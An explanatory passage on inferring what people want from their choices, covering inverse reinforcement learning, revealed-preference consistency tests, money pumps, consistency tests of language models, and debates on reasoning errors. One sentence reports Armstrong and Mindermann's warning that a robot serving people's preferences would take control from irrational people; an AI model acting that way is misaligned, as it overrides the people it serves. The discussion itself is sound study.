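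Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour they observed was optimal, but too many rewards still fit it. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, because no action changes the reward. Anybody's behaviour could therefore be explained by their wanting nothing at all. To narrow the choice, Ng and Russell looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the preference for wide margins doesn't come from the agent's behaviour.

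Many later methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one. In the standard version, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(*ηd*), where *d* is the difference in value between them and *η* measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose the comedian watches the cartoon four evenings out of five and goes to an open-mic night on the fifth. The odds are 4 to 1, so *ηd* is ln 4, or about 1.39. If *η* is 1, the cartoon is worth 1.39 more to him than the open-mic night. If *η* is 10, it is worth only 0.14 more. His choices determine *ηd* but not *η* or *d* separately, a point that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes more generally. If *η* were −1, he would tend to pick the worse option, and the open-mic night would be worth 1.39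 more. The method excludes this by assuming that *η* is positive.

The method works only if his choices vary. If he watched the cartoon every evening, an evaluator could conclude that he preferred it but not by how much. *Inferring Transferable Rewards* excludes perfectly predictable agents for a similar reason.

Fixing *η* still doesn't single out one reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding a bonus for arriving in a situation and subtracting it when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting, doesn't change the behaviour. Econometricians and machine-learning researchers have each adopted a convention for choosing among these rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) adds that any policy that gives every action some chance can be explained as the noisy pursuit of some reward, but that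 this need not be the agent's real reward. If Scott Alexander's robot occasionally misfired, the method would assign it a reward for shooting at blue things.

### The planner and the reward

The problem gets much worse without an assumption about how well people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy (*π*) as the result of a reward (*R*), which represents what the person wants, and a planner (*p*), which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. So *p*(*R*) = *π*, and an observer sees only *π*.

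Even an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation can't rule out any reward as the person's own, because for any policy *π* and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs *π*. If the observer tries to help the person anyway, then whatever she does, there is a possible reward by which she falls short by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

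A planner that ignores what the person wants is a silly explanation, and scientists usually deal with silly explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Three silly explanations do very well on this measure:

- The person wants nothing, and would do *π* whatever the reward was.
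- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing what *π* prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing what *π* prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce *π*, so none can be much shorter than *π*. These three add only a few lines of program to *π*. A sensible explanation would have to add a lot more, because it must specify how biased the person is and when. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. To separate this bias from what people want, the explanation would need a figure for the size of the effect on each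 good.

They prove that the silly explanations are among the shortest, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, partly on the grounds that nobody has found a simple theory of human rationality in several thousand years of looking. But even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who wants a thing from someone who wants the opposite and always chooses wrongly. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any explanation that fits, and have the planner reverse it back before using it, the new explanation fits equally well and is hardly any longer.

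### Three evenings

Suppose an observer has recorded three choices the comedian made. He chose the cartoon over a comedian's memoir, and on another evening he chose it over an open-mic night. When the cartoon wasn't showing, he chose the memoir over the open-mic night. The table gives three explanations, with invented scores for what each option is worth to him.

| What he wants | Cartoon | Memoir | Open-mic night | How he chooses | Mistakes |
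|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To enjoy the evening | 8 | 5 | 3 | Highest score | 0 of 3 |
| To enjoy the evening and make progress in comedy | 8 + 1 = 9 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 3 + 9 = 12 | Most enjoyment, forgetting about progress | 3 of 3 |
| The opposite of enjoying the evening | −8 | −5 | −3 | Lowest score | 3 of 3 |

On the first explanation, which Hanson and Caplan would presumably favour, he isn't very interested in comedy and has chosen perfectly. On the second, which is close to Salamon's, he has picked the worse option every time. On the third, he hates the cartoon and reliably chooses whatever he likes least. Nobody would believe the third explanation, but the record is consistent with it.

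More observations may not help. Suppose he books open-mic nights a month ahead and cancels each one on the day. This suggests he wants to go but gives in to temptation. But he may instead enjoy feeling like a comedian with a booking, and have learned that he can have both that feeling and the cartoon. This explanation is more complicated than the first one in the table, but under it, he still never makes a mistake.

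Economists face a more realistic version of this problem when they study patience. People often act as if a reward matters less to them the longer they must wait for it, and this may reflect what they want. But a perfectly patient person could act the same way if she foresaw the future poorly and put less trust in her estimates of distant rewards. Further assumptions can separate the two explanations. For example, if poor foresight is the cause, she should seem more patient in matters she knows well.

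### What has to be added

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that, with suitable extra assumptions, economists can use people's choices to infer both what they prefer and how they fail to get it. Suppose Ruth must name today the snack she will choose next week, and will get £5 if she names it correctly. She names fruit, but next week she is hungry and takes the chocolate. If she had named chocolate, she would have got the £5 as well, so she seems to have made a mistake, whichever snack she likes better. This assumes that she would rather have £5 than not, and that she wasn't naming fruit to commit herself to it. Both assumptions are reasonable, but her choice of snack doesn't establish either.

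A person's bias can even make their goal easier to infer, if the evaluator knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole and two rewards. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her route doesn't reveal which one she wants. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But an evaluator who mistook the optimist for a rational person might conclude that she didn't mind falling in.

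Other assumptions are easier to dispute. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) assumes that people stop making mistakes once they have experienced their options. If the comedian tried an open-mic night and went back to *Garfield*, his choice would count as a real preference, even though one bad night might have put him off something he would have come to love. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) devised a test of whether apparent mistakes fit a model in which people gather information only when it is worth the effort. Under that model, someone who didn't compare salaries before starting a long training course might have been sensibly saving effort. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) still assumes that some of the players are close to optimal. According to Dembo, methods of estimating preferences from error-prone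 choices inevitably add assumptions about those preferences. Dembo's own method infers error from how much a person's choices conflict with one another, but it assumes an underlying rational process.

Asking the comedian what he wants doesn't settle what his goal is, because answering a question is also behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it too. A man would say "I want to be a great comedian" if he wanted that, but also if he wanted admiration and had noticed that people admire ambition. His answer is evidence of his goal only if people usually tell the truth about such things, and Caplan thinks they often don't when the truth sounds bad.

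Researchers can also let people reconsider their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Many participants whose choices broke these rules changed their choices. Tosun and Navarro-Martinez, in *Mistakes versus Preferences in Games*, also let people reconsider, and found that most departures from supposedly rational play were preferences, not mistakes. Both studies give more weight to people's reconsidered choices than to their first ones. That is often sensible, but someone who reconsiders in front of an experimenter may also be trying to look reasonable.

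Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She would call in either case, even though the two goals are opposites. If we could see that she had considered only the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. With a real person, though, someone would first have to decide which brain activity was an estimate of the chances of winning.

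A third approach is to learn people's biases from data, which Shah and colleagues tried in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Learning a planner, or model of how a person plans, could work better than assuming the wrong one. But they had to replace an exact planner with an approximate one that a computer could learn, and the replacement lost much more accuracy than the learning gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

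*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting examples of behaviour on tasks where the reward is known or someone can label it, and learning from them how behaviour relates to reward. This would rule out the comedian who wants the opposite of what he chooses, provided the examples are right. But if an experimenter tells people to win coins and records that as their reward, the system will count every departure from winning coins as a bias, even by people who misunderstood the game or wanted something else. It then has to assume that people make the same mistakes in their own lives as in the experiment.

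### Choosing him a present

Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour as well as what people are likely to want. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and where he went wrong, so people must share some of these assumptions.

The theorem concerns an observer who already knows everything a person would ever do. If she still can't tell whether he chose well, observing more of his behaviour won't help, and she has to decide partly by her own view of how someone in his position ought to choose. One could reply that every inference needs assumptions, including a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease, and nobody accuses the doctor of imposing a standard on the patient. But if the doctor is wrong, a later test or the patient's death may show it.

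I think this is unavoidable, and how objectionable it is depends on the assumption. Nearly everyone would accept that they don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, and that is enough to rule out the third comedian. It doesn't help us choose between the first two, which is where Hanson and Salamon would disagree. To choose, we need a view about whether a man who keeps preferring tonight's enjoyment has forgotten his career or doesn't much care about it. People's views on this vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

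In *The End of Hypocrisy?*, a message to an online mailing list, Hanson (2003) complained that the discussion there had got stuck on what the word "want" should mean. He thought it more useful to ask whether it is good to give people what they want or what they say they want. If "want" means whatever best predicts a man's conduct, then the man in Caplan's example wants to drink, but it doesn't follow that his friends should buy him a drink.

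All three explanations predict that the comedian will spend his evenings the same way, so a friend who only wants to know whether he will be in on Tuesday can use any of them. But a friend choosing his birthday present needs to know which is right. He would like a *Garfield* box set if the first is right, but comedy lessons would be better for him if the second is, perhaps with someone to make him attend. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served people's preferences would take control away from those who were irrational. The friend can ask him what he would like, but she will still have to decide whether to believe him.

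## Is consistency a fairer test, since it names no goal?

Economists can judge the comedian's choices without deciding what he wants. They check whether a single utility function could have produced all of them, and he fails only if none could. He may want fame, money or quiet evenings, and the economist needn't know which. If an evaluator can judge people without imposing a goal on them, this looks like the way to do it.

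### Two baskets of fruit

Suppose mangoes cost £1 and peaches £2, and Nadia buys 2 mangoes and 4 peaches. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 mangoes and 2 peaches.

| | 2 mangoes, 4 peaches | 4 mangoes, 2 peaches |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (mangoes £1, peaches £2) | £10, bought | £8 |
| Week 2 (mangoes £2, peaches £1) | £8 | £10, bought |

In week 1 she could have bought the mango basket and spent the remaining £2 on more fruit. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must like the peach basket better. In week 2 she could have bought the peach basket with £2 to spare, so she must like the mango basket better. Her choices therefore fit no utility function, because none can rank each basket above the other.

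Nadia has broken a rule that economists call the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. It forbids conflicts like hers, including those that run through a chain of several purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases obeys GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with quantity would make every purchase the best one available.

Checking this doesn't require trying out every utility function. As Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains, it is enough to look for a few numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values to Nadia of the baskets she bought in weeks 1 and 2, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be what an extra pound was worth to her in each week. The basket she passed over cost £2 less than the one she bought, so it must have been worse by at least the value of £2:

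*u*₂ − *u*₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and *u*₁ − *u*₂ ≤ −2λ₂.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if extra money is worth anything to her.

The test depends on the mild assumption that the shopper wants more, because a shopper who is indifferent to everything maximises her utility whatever she buys. Similarly, a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy.

Detailed records of one person's choices almost always contain some violations, according to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), so economists usually report how serious the violations are. The common measure is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index*. To calculate it, the economist shrinks every budget by the same proportion and counts the chosen basket as preferred only to baskets that fit within the smaller budget. If Nadia's £10 counts as £9, the £8 baskets fit with money to spare, and the conflict remains. If it counts as £8, they use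 the whole budget and the conflict disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8. Someone with no conflicts scores 1.

Shoppers with the same index can waste different shares of their money. Nadia, whose index is 0.8, could have saved 20% by swapping the weeks, buying the same two baskets for £16 instead of £20. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) gives another pair of purchases with an index of 0.8 where swapping would have saved 35%. He also imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two sets of tastes. Alice follows the same set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both score 0.8, although Alice is much steadier.

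Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability*, interpret the index more carefully, as a measure of how far someone overspends to reach her "utility targets". On this reading, there is some utility function by which Nadia could never have done better while spending 20% less. But the economist constructs that function to fit her purchases, and it needn't describe what she wants.

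### Who was coming to stay

Suppose Nadia's sister, who loves peaches, was staying in week 1, and her father, who loves mangoes, in week 2. Then nothing is wrong with her shopping. Buying the fruits in the opposite order would have saved £4, but neither guest would have had the fruit they love.

An economist who knew this could treat peaches for her sister and peaches for her father as different goods, which would remove the conflict. But no two purchases happen on exactly the same occasion, so if every difference counts, nobody can ever be inconsistent. The economist has to decide that a sister's visit is a good reason to buy different fruit and that the music playing in the shop, for example, is not. The test therefore depends on a view about which reasons are good, even though it names no goal.

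Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, adapt a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A fruit basket reaches a dinner guest with one apple left in it, and he politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Formally, adding a second apple has reversed his preference between an apple and nothing, which breaks a standard consistency rule. But he is consistently following his own rule of not taking the last apple. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something beyond them, such as the person's "objectives, values, or norms".

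Even when two choices really conflict, a consistency test doesn't show which one was the mistake. Welfare economists have tried to answer that question by other means.

### Twenty-five rounds in the Netherlands

Experimenters can avoid some of these difficulties by keeping the occasion the same. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one. Only one account would pay out, with a 50% chance for each, and the exchange rate between the two changed from round to round. At the end, a computer picked one round, and participants received 25 cents for each point they had won in it.

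The average index was 0.881. For comparison, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, and their average was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. But only 22.8% of the real participants had no violations. Younger, richer and better-educated people tended to score higher.

Consistency was also associated with wealth. Households had 15–19% more wealth on average when the person most involved in their finances had an index one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education, occupation and family structure. Also allowing for attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expected lifespan made little difference.

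This is some evidence that the index captures a skill people use outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that being inconsistent makes people lose money. People who are careful with points may also be careful with bills, and managing a lot of money may give people practice at this sort of task.

Choi and colleagues argue that if no utility function fits someone's choices, those choices "cannot be considered purposeful". But people can get a perfect consistency score of 1 for silly reasons. Someone who puts every point in the blue account gets a 1 because her choices maximise blue points, even though in many rounds she could have had more points in red for the same chance of being paid. Twenty-nine participants almost always put everything in the same account.

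To catch such choices, the researchers added a second standard, that nobody should accept a clearly worse gamble. They combined each person's choices with a copy in which the two accounts were swapped. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay, anyone who favoured the more expensive one was now inconsistent across the combined choices. The average index fell to 0.733. Most participants would probably agree with this standard if someone explained it, but it concerns what they should want from the accounts, and it doesn't follow from consistency alone.

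A consistency test helps even less with Anna Salamon's complaint. The comedian passes it because one ranking, with the cartoon first and the open-mic night last, fits all three of his recorded choices. If Lionhearted always posts comments instead of writing the book, that is consistent too.

### Machines that score a perfect 1

A simple program can also get a perfect score by spending half its points on each of two goods, whatever their prices. An agent maximising the product of the two quantities would spend the same way, but the program doesn't represent that product or any other goal.

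In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the shopping test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. The model chose between risky assets, between payments now and in a month, between payments to itself and to someone else, and between meat and tomatoes. Andrews reports that its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But its scores fell significantly when Chen and colleagues gave prices in points per unit instead of units per point, although the available options were the same.

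*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and social tests with four models and found higher scores in the larger ones. In the risk test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, while small Llama and Qwen models averaged 0.953 and 0.980. People had averaged between 0.881 and 0.980 in similar experiments. Putting all 25 questions in one prompt, or making the models choose from a fixed list of answers, lowered the small models' scores.

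By 2026, researchers were testing models on much more than shopping:

- Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had found the same pattern when models only had to say which outcomes they preferred.
- Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose investments. The models ranked them almost perfectly consistently. But moving an option to another place on the list could change how much a model valued it, and so could adding a third option that was plainly worse.
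- Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. The difference between the prices of two items should match the payment that would make the person indifferent to exchanging them. They found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

These results don't contradict one another, because an agent can rank its options consistently and still be erratic about how much better one is than another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter.

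Andrews proposes using consistency to train models as well as to test them. Developers could generate large numbers of shopping problems and penalise a model when its answers conflict, without anyone supplying the correct answers. He recommends testing a model in one role at a time, since it isn't clear that its answers should agree across different roles. Someone then has to decide what counts as the same role, which is like the problem Nadia had with her guests. He also stresses that a perfectly consistent model could have terrible aims.

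### Paying to go round in circles

The main argument for caring about consistency is the *money pump*. Suppose Tom prefers a pen to a notebook, a mug to a pen, and a notebook to a mug, and will pay 10p each time to swap what he has for something he prefers. He starts with the notebook and pays for the pen, then the mug, then the notebook again. He is back where he started and 30p poorer, and a dealer could repeat this until his money ran out.

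If this argument works, consistency isn't an imposed standard. The dealer never tells Tom what to want. Tom would rather have the notebook and his 30p than the notebook alone, so he has done badly by his own standards.

The argument is less convincing for Nadia. If the prices kept alternating, a dealer with a good fridge could buy each basket in the week it cost £8, sell it to her for £10 in the week she wanted it, and make £4 a fortnight. But if she wants peaches when her sister visits and mangoes when her father does, the dealer is only providing the ordinary service of a grocer.

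The argument also assumes that people can rank any two options, and often they can't. Suppose Elif has a place at a law school, with a £1,000 bursary, and could swap it for a place at a music school. She can't say that either is better, but she doesn't consider them exactly equal, because losing the bursary wouldn't make her prefer the music place. So she might swap the law place for the music place, and then swap that for a law place without the bursary. She never accepts anything she thinks is worse than what she has, but she ends up £1,000 down.

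A defender of consistency could reply that this is a good reason for Elif to make up her mind. But she could instead remember what she has given up and refuse anything worse than that. Like Maria, who wanted to settle in either of two cities, she needs to remember her earlier choices rather than rank her options more strictly. What she accepts will then depend on what she has already turned down, so an observer who ignores her earlier choices may think she is inconsistent. The shopping test has the same weakness. If Nadia couldn't compare the two baskets, even with £2 of extra fruit in the cheaper one, she could score 0.8 without ever buying a basket she thought worse than another she could afford.

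A more practical objection is that people hardly ever encounter a money pump. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature and found 107 articles, but no demonstration of a person being continually exploited because of cyclical preferences.

They also looked at *preference reversals*. Someone may choose a lottery ticket with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a big prize, but then ask $3 for the first ticket and $5 for the second. A dealer could sell her the second ticket for $5, exchange it for the first, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3. She would be $2 poorer and have no ticket. Of 1,036 articles they found on the subject, only four tested whether people lost money like this. In one, a third of participants made reversals at first, but fewer than 5% did after nine rounds of this trading.

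Some evidence suggests that inconsistency can be harmless or even helpful. In one study of 125 academics, almost all economists, the consistency of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with the accuracy of those beliefs. In another, with more than 800 participants, people who broke standard rules of consistency earned more on average than those who obeyed them. Arkes and colleagues also describe a calculation by the biologist Alasdair Houston and others about an animal choosing where to forage in winter. At some levels of energy reserves, its best choices among three patches form a cycle.

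Arkes and colleagues add that most researchers hadn't checked whether inconsistency leaves people worse off, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it is harmless. The four trading studies also support the money-pump argument in one respect, because people mostly stopped making reversals once they had to pay for them. That may be why money pumps are so hard to find. It also suggests that people accept consistency as a standard when they can see what breaking it costs, though perhaps they only learned to be wary of the dealer.

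Money pumps may be a more serious problem for machines than for people. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues, who were able to exploit language models this way. Tom will probably notice when he gets his notebook back, but a model may have no record of what it agreed to in an earlier conversation. Buchanan and Foster worry about people who let models make financial choices for them, since a trader who found a cycle in the model's choices could keep taking their money. The user would then have good reason to object even if the model has no preferences of its own, because the user wanted to keep the money and the model failed at that assigned goal.

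### The twitching robot

An agent that is perfectly consistent and that nobody can exploit might still not have a goal. Rohin Shah argues this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He is responding to the idea that a very intelligent machine would avoid being exploited, would therefore act as if it were maximising *expected utility* (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and would therefore pursue goals. Shah denies that acting as if it were maximising expected utility implies that the machine pursues goals.

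His reason is that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of the world. One such function gives 1 to the action the policy takes after each history and 0 to any other action. It is like the reward function for Armstrong and Mindermann's person who is rewarded for doing whatever he was going to do anyway.

Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches, which perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 for each of those twitches. There is also no particular way to exploit the robot, since it is hard to see what it would pay for. An agent that always takes the action starting with the letter "A" is just as consistent. Shah agrees that nobody would build such machines, but he argues that consistency and intelligence alone don't make an agent goal-directed. If future machines do have goals, that will be for some further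 reason, such as people choosing to build them that way. He does expect that an agent that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function will usually be goal-directed.

On Shah's construction, Nadia gets a utility of 1 for buying the peach basket in week 1 and 1 for buying the mango basket in week 2, so her choices don't conflict. Her index was 0.8 only because the economist assumed that her utility depended on nothing but the numbers of mangoes and peaches. If there is no limit on what a person may care about, everyone passes the test, including the robot. The evaluator has to set a limit to make it possible to fail, and the person may care about something outside that limit.

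Language models are a less artificial example of consistency without much sign of a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was selected as the best. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high, and sometimes low.

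If the rankings described goals, the models should have worked harder for the outcomes they preferred, but they didn't. Judges who couldn't see which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work, because judges preferred what they produced when simply urged to try hard in 76.8% of comparisons. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or were already doing their best for any decent cause. But their consistent choices were a poor guide to what they would work for.

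### Two parked cars

Katja Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), a post for the research group AI Impacts. She accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function. In her example, an airline could say a traveller had been money-pumped because she paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The traveller wouldn't worry, because she wanted to visit Paris.

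Grace thinks Shah's conclusion is too strong, because consistency can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible, and because an agent's behaviour can look fine from outside and still conflict with its preferences. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple has a reason to settle their disagreement and will probably drive off eventually.

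An agent with conflicting preferences may keep giving away money for nothing. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to do so, and Grace guesses that such changes tend to make agents more goal-directed. She doesn't claim that this pressure to change is strong, and humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure may not apply at all to something that has only habits of behaviour and no preferences.

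Shah responded that Grace was answering a different claim from the one he had meant, and the two positions are largely compatible. He is right that a perfect consistency score doesn't show that an agent has goals. She may be right that agents which already have preferences, and can reflect on them, tend to become more goal-directed as they remove conflicts between them. But her argument needs more evidence about how agents actually remove these conflicts, since the second couple could end theirs by deciding that they like it in the car.

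Grace's second reason also makes the test harder to use on people. If inconsistency is a conflict between what someone does and what they actually prefer, an evaluator can't find it without knowing what they prefer. The test was attractive because it didn't seem to require that knowledge. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour can miss a real conflict, as with the second car, or find one that isn't there, as with Nadia.

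Consistency is therefore an imposed standard too, although it demands less than most. Polisson and Quah call fitting a utility function to choices "normatively uncontroversial" in the research on revealed preference, but shoppers haven't necessarily agreed to it. Nadia can want whatever she likes, but she has to be able to rank her options, keep the same ranking from week to week, and care only about things on the economist's list. Sometimes people will readily accept this standard. Tom, once he sees that he has paid 30p for his own notebook, will probably agree that he has gone wrong somewhere. But if someone shows Nadia a score of 0.8, she can reply that her father doesn't like peaches, which the score doesn't take into account.

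## When does a departure from a standard count as a mistake?

Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether people who break a rule of logic or consistency have made a mistake, as Tom did with his notebook, or had a good reason, as Nadia may have had with her fruit. Psychologists have mostly argued about reasoning, which is usually judged by logic or probability theory, while economists have argued about choices, which are judged by whether they fit a stable set of preferences.

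### Can an experiment show that people reason badly?

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show people to be irrational. His argument depends on where the rules of good reasoning come from. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had earlier said that people justify rules and the inferences they accept by checking them against each other and adjusting both until they agree. John Rawls later called this agreement *reflective equilibrium*.

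As Buckwalter and Stich explain in a commentary on Elqayam and Evans's *Subtracting “ought” from “is”* (2011), Cohen then compared reasoning with grammar. A linguist works out the rules of a language from the sentences its speakers accept, and ignores slips of the tongue. A psychologist can likewise work out how people reason by collecting the inferences they accept and finding the simplest rules that fit most of them. But on Goodman's view, a philosopher who wants to know how people *ought* to reason would use the same method and end up with the same rules. People may still slip when they are tired or a question confuses them, but their underlying ability, or *competence*, can't be at fault.

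If 80% of participants break a rule of logic, then on Cohen's view either the question misled them or the experimenter applied the wrong rule.

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that participants with higher cognitive ability mostly gave more of the answers that experimenters counted as correct. If the experimenters had the wrong rules, it would be odd for the ablest participants to follow them. But as Thompson points out in a commentary, able people may just be better at understanding the instructions. Stanovich and West also found later that ability makes no difference to some biases in decision making.

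A better answer to Cohen is that people often accept a rule they have broken once someone explains it. Stanovich's commentary cites a study by Koehler and James of people who tend to match their guesses to the probabilities. Suppose a light is red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, at random. Someone who guesses red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, whereas someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time. When Koehler and James described the better strategy to people who had been matching, they rated it as better than their own.

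Gold, Colman and Pulford give a simpler example in their commentary. Most people who have to choose quickly between 96 × 69 cents and 87 × 78 cents take the first. The first option comes to $66.24 and the second to $67.86, and people soon change their minds when someone points this out.

Cohen could reply that these people had the right rules and slipped in applying them. That seems true of the multiplication. But Cohen would still be conceding that they made a mistake by a standard they accept, and denying only that it shows a defect in their competence. That distinction may not matter much to someone who missed out on $1.62 because of the mistake.

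Buckwalter and Stich raise a different objection, based on the view of many psychologists that people reason with two systems. One is fast and automatic, and the other is slow and partly learned from teachers and the surrounding culture. If so, nobody has a single underlying competence, and the rules in the slow system probably differ from person to person. It is hard to believe that all of those rules are faultless.

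### Four cards

The psychologists Elqayam and Evans think their colleagues should spend less time on whether people reason correctly. They use *normativism* for the idea that human thinking reflects a formal system, such as logic or probability theory, and that psychologists should measure it against that system. They object mainly to the claim that people *ought* to conform to the system, whatever their goals. They don't object to telling a driver that she ought to take the second exit from a roundabout, because that "ought" only means the exit leads where she is going.

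Their main worry is what they call the *arbitration problem*. In most memory experiments, nobody disputes what counts as an error, because a word either was on the list or wasn't. In reasoning experiments, two respectable systems often give different answers to the same question, and someone has to choose between them.

The best-known case is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, G, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must turn over only the cards they need to check the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct answer in logic is the A and the 7, since only a card with an A and no 3 could break the rule. Turning over the 3 can't refute the rule, because the rule doesn't say that every 3 has an A behind it. Only about 10% of participants choose the A and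 the 7, and a common choice is the A and the 3.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argue that the common choices make sense if people are looking for the most informative cards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four cards come from a large pack in which 10% of the letters are As and 20% of the numbers are 3s. The participant thinks it equally likely that the rule holds throughout the pack and that the letters and numbers are unrelated. A card is informative if turning it over would help her tell which is true.

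| Card she turns | What might be behind it | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if unrelated | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a 3 | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| 3 | an A | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 7 | an A | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| G | a 3 | 11% | 20% | 0.01 |

One bit would settle the question. If *a* and *b* are the two chances in a row, the expected information is H((*a* + *b*)/2) − (H(*a*) + H(*b*))/2, where H(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*) measures how uncertain an outcome with chance *x* is. The 3 is more informative than the 7 because As are rare. Even if the rule is false, there is probably no A behind the 7, so she usually learns very little from turning it. If half the letters were As and 60% of the numbers were 3s, the 7 would be more informative than the 3.

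A participant who turns the A and the 3 has therefore failed by the standard of logic but done well by the standard of information. Logic is the right standard if she wants to know for certain whether these four cards obey the rule, but information is a better one if she thinks they are a sample from a larger pack. The instructions suggest the first reading, but people seldom meet a rule outside a laboratory that covers only four things.

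Psychologists have tried to settle such disputes with data. In 1999 Stanovich proposed that the answers people move towards as they understand a task better are a clue to the right standard. Since the ablest participants tended to choose the A and the 7, he concluded that logic was the right standard for this task. Oaksford and Chater's theory, by contrast, explains what most participants choose. According to Elqayam and Evans, both programmes infer what people *ought* to do from what people *do*, which is like arguing that we shouldn't fly because we naturally fear heights. The two sides agree on how many people chose each card, but one gives more weight to the ablest and the other to the majority, and the results can't show which is right. (Elqayam and Evans add that Stanovich and West no longer settle disputes this way.)

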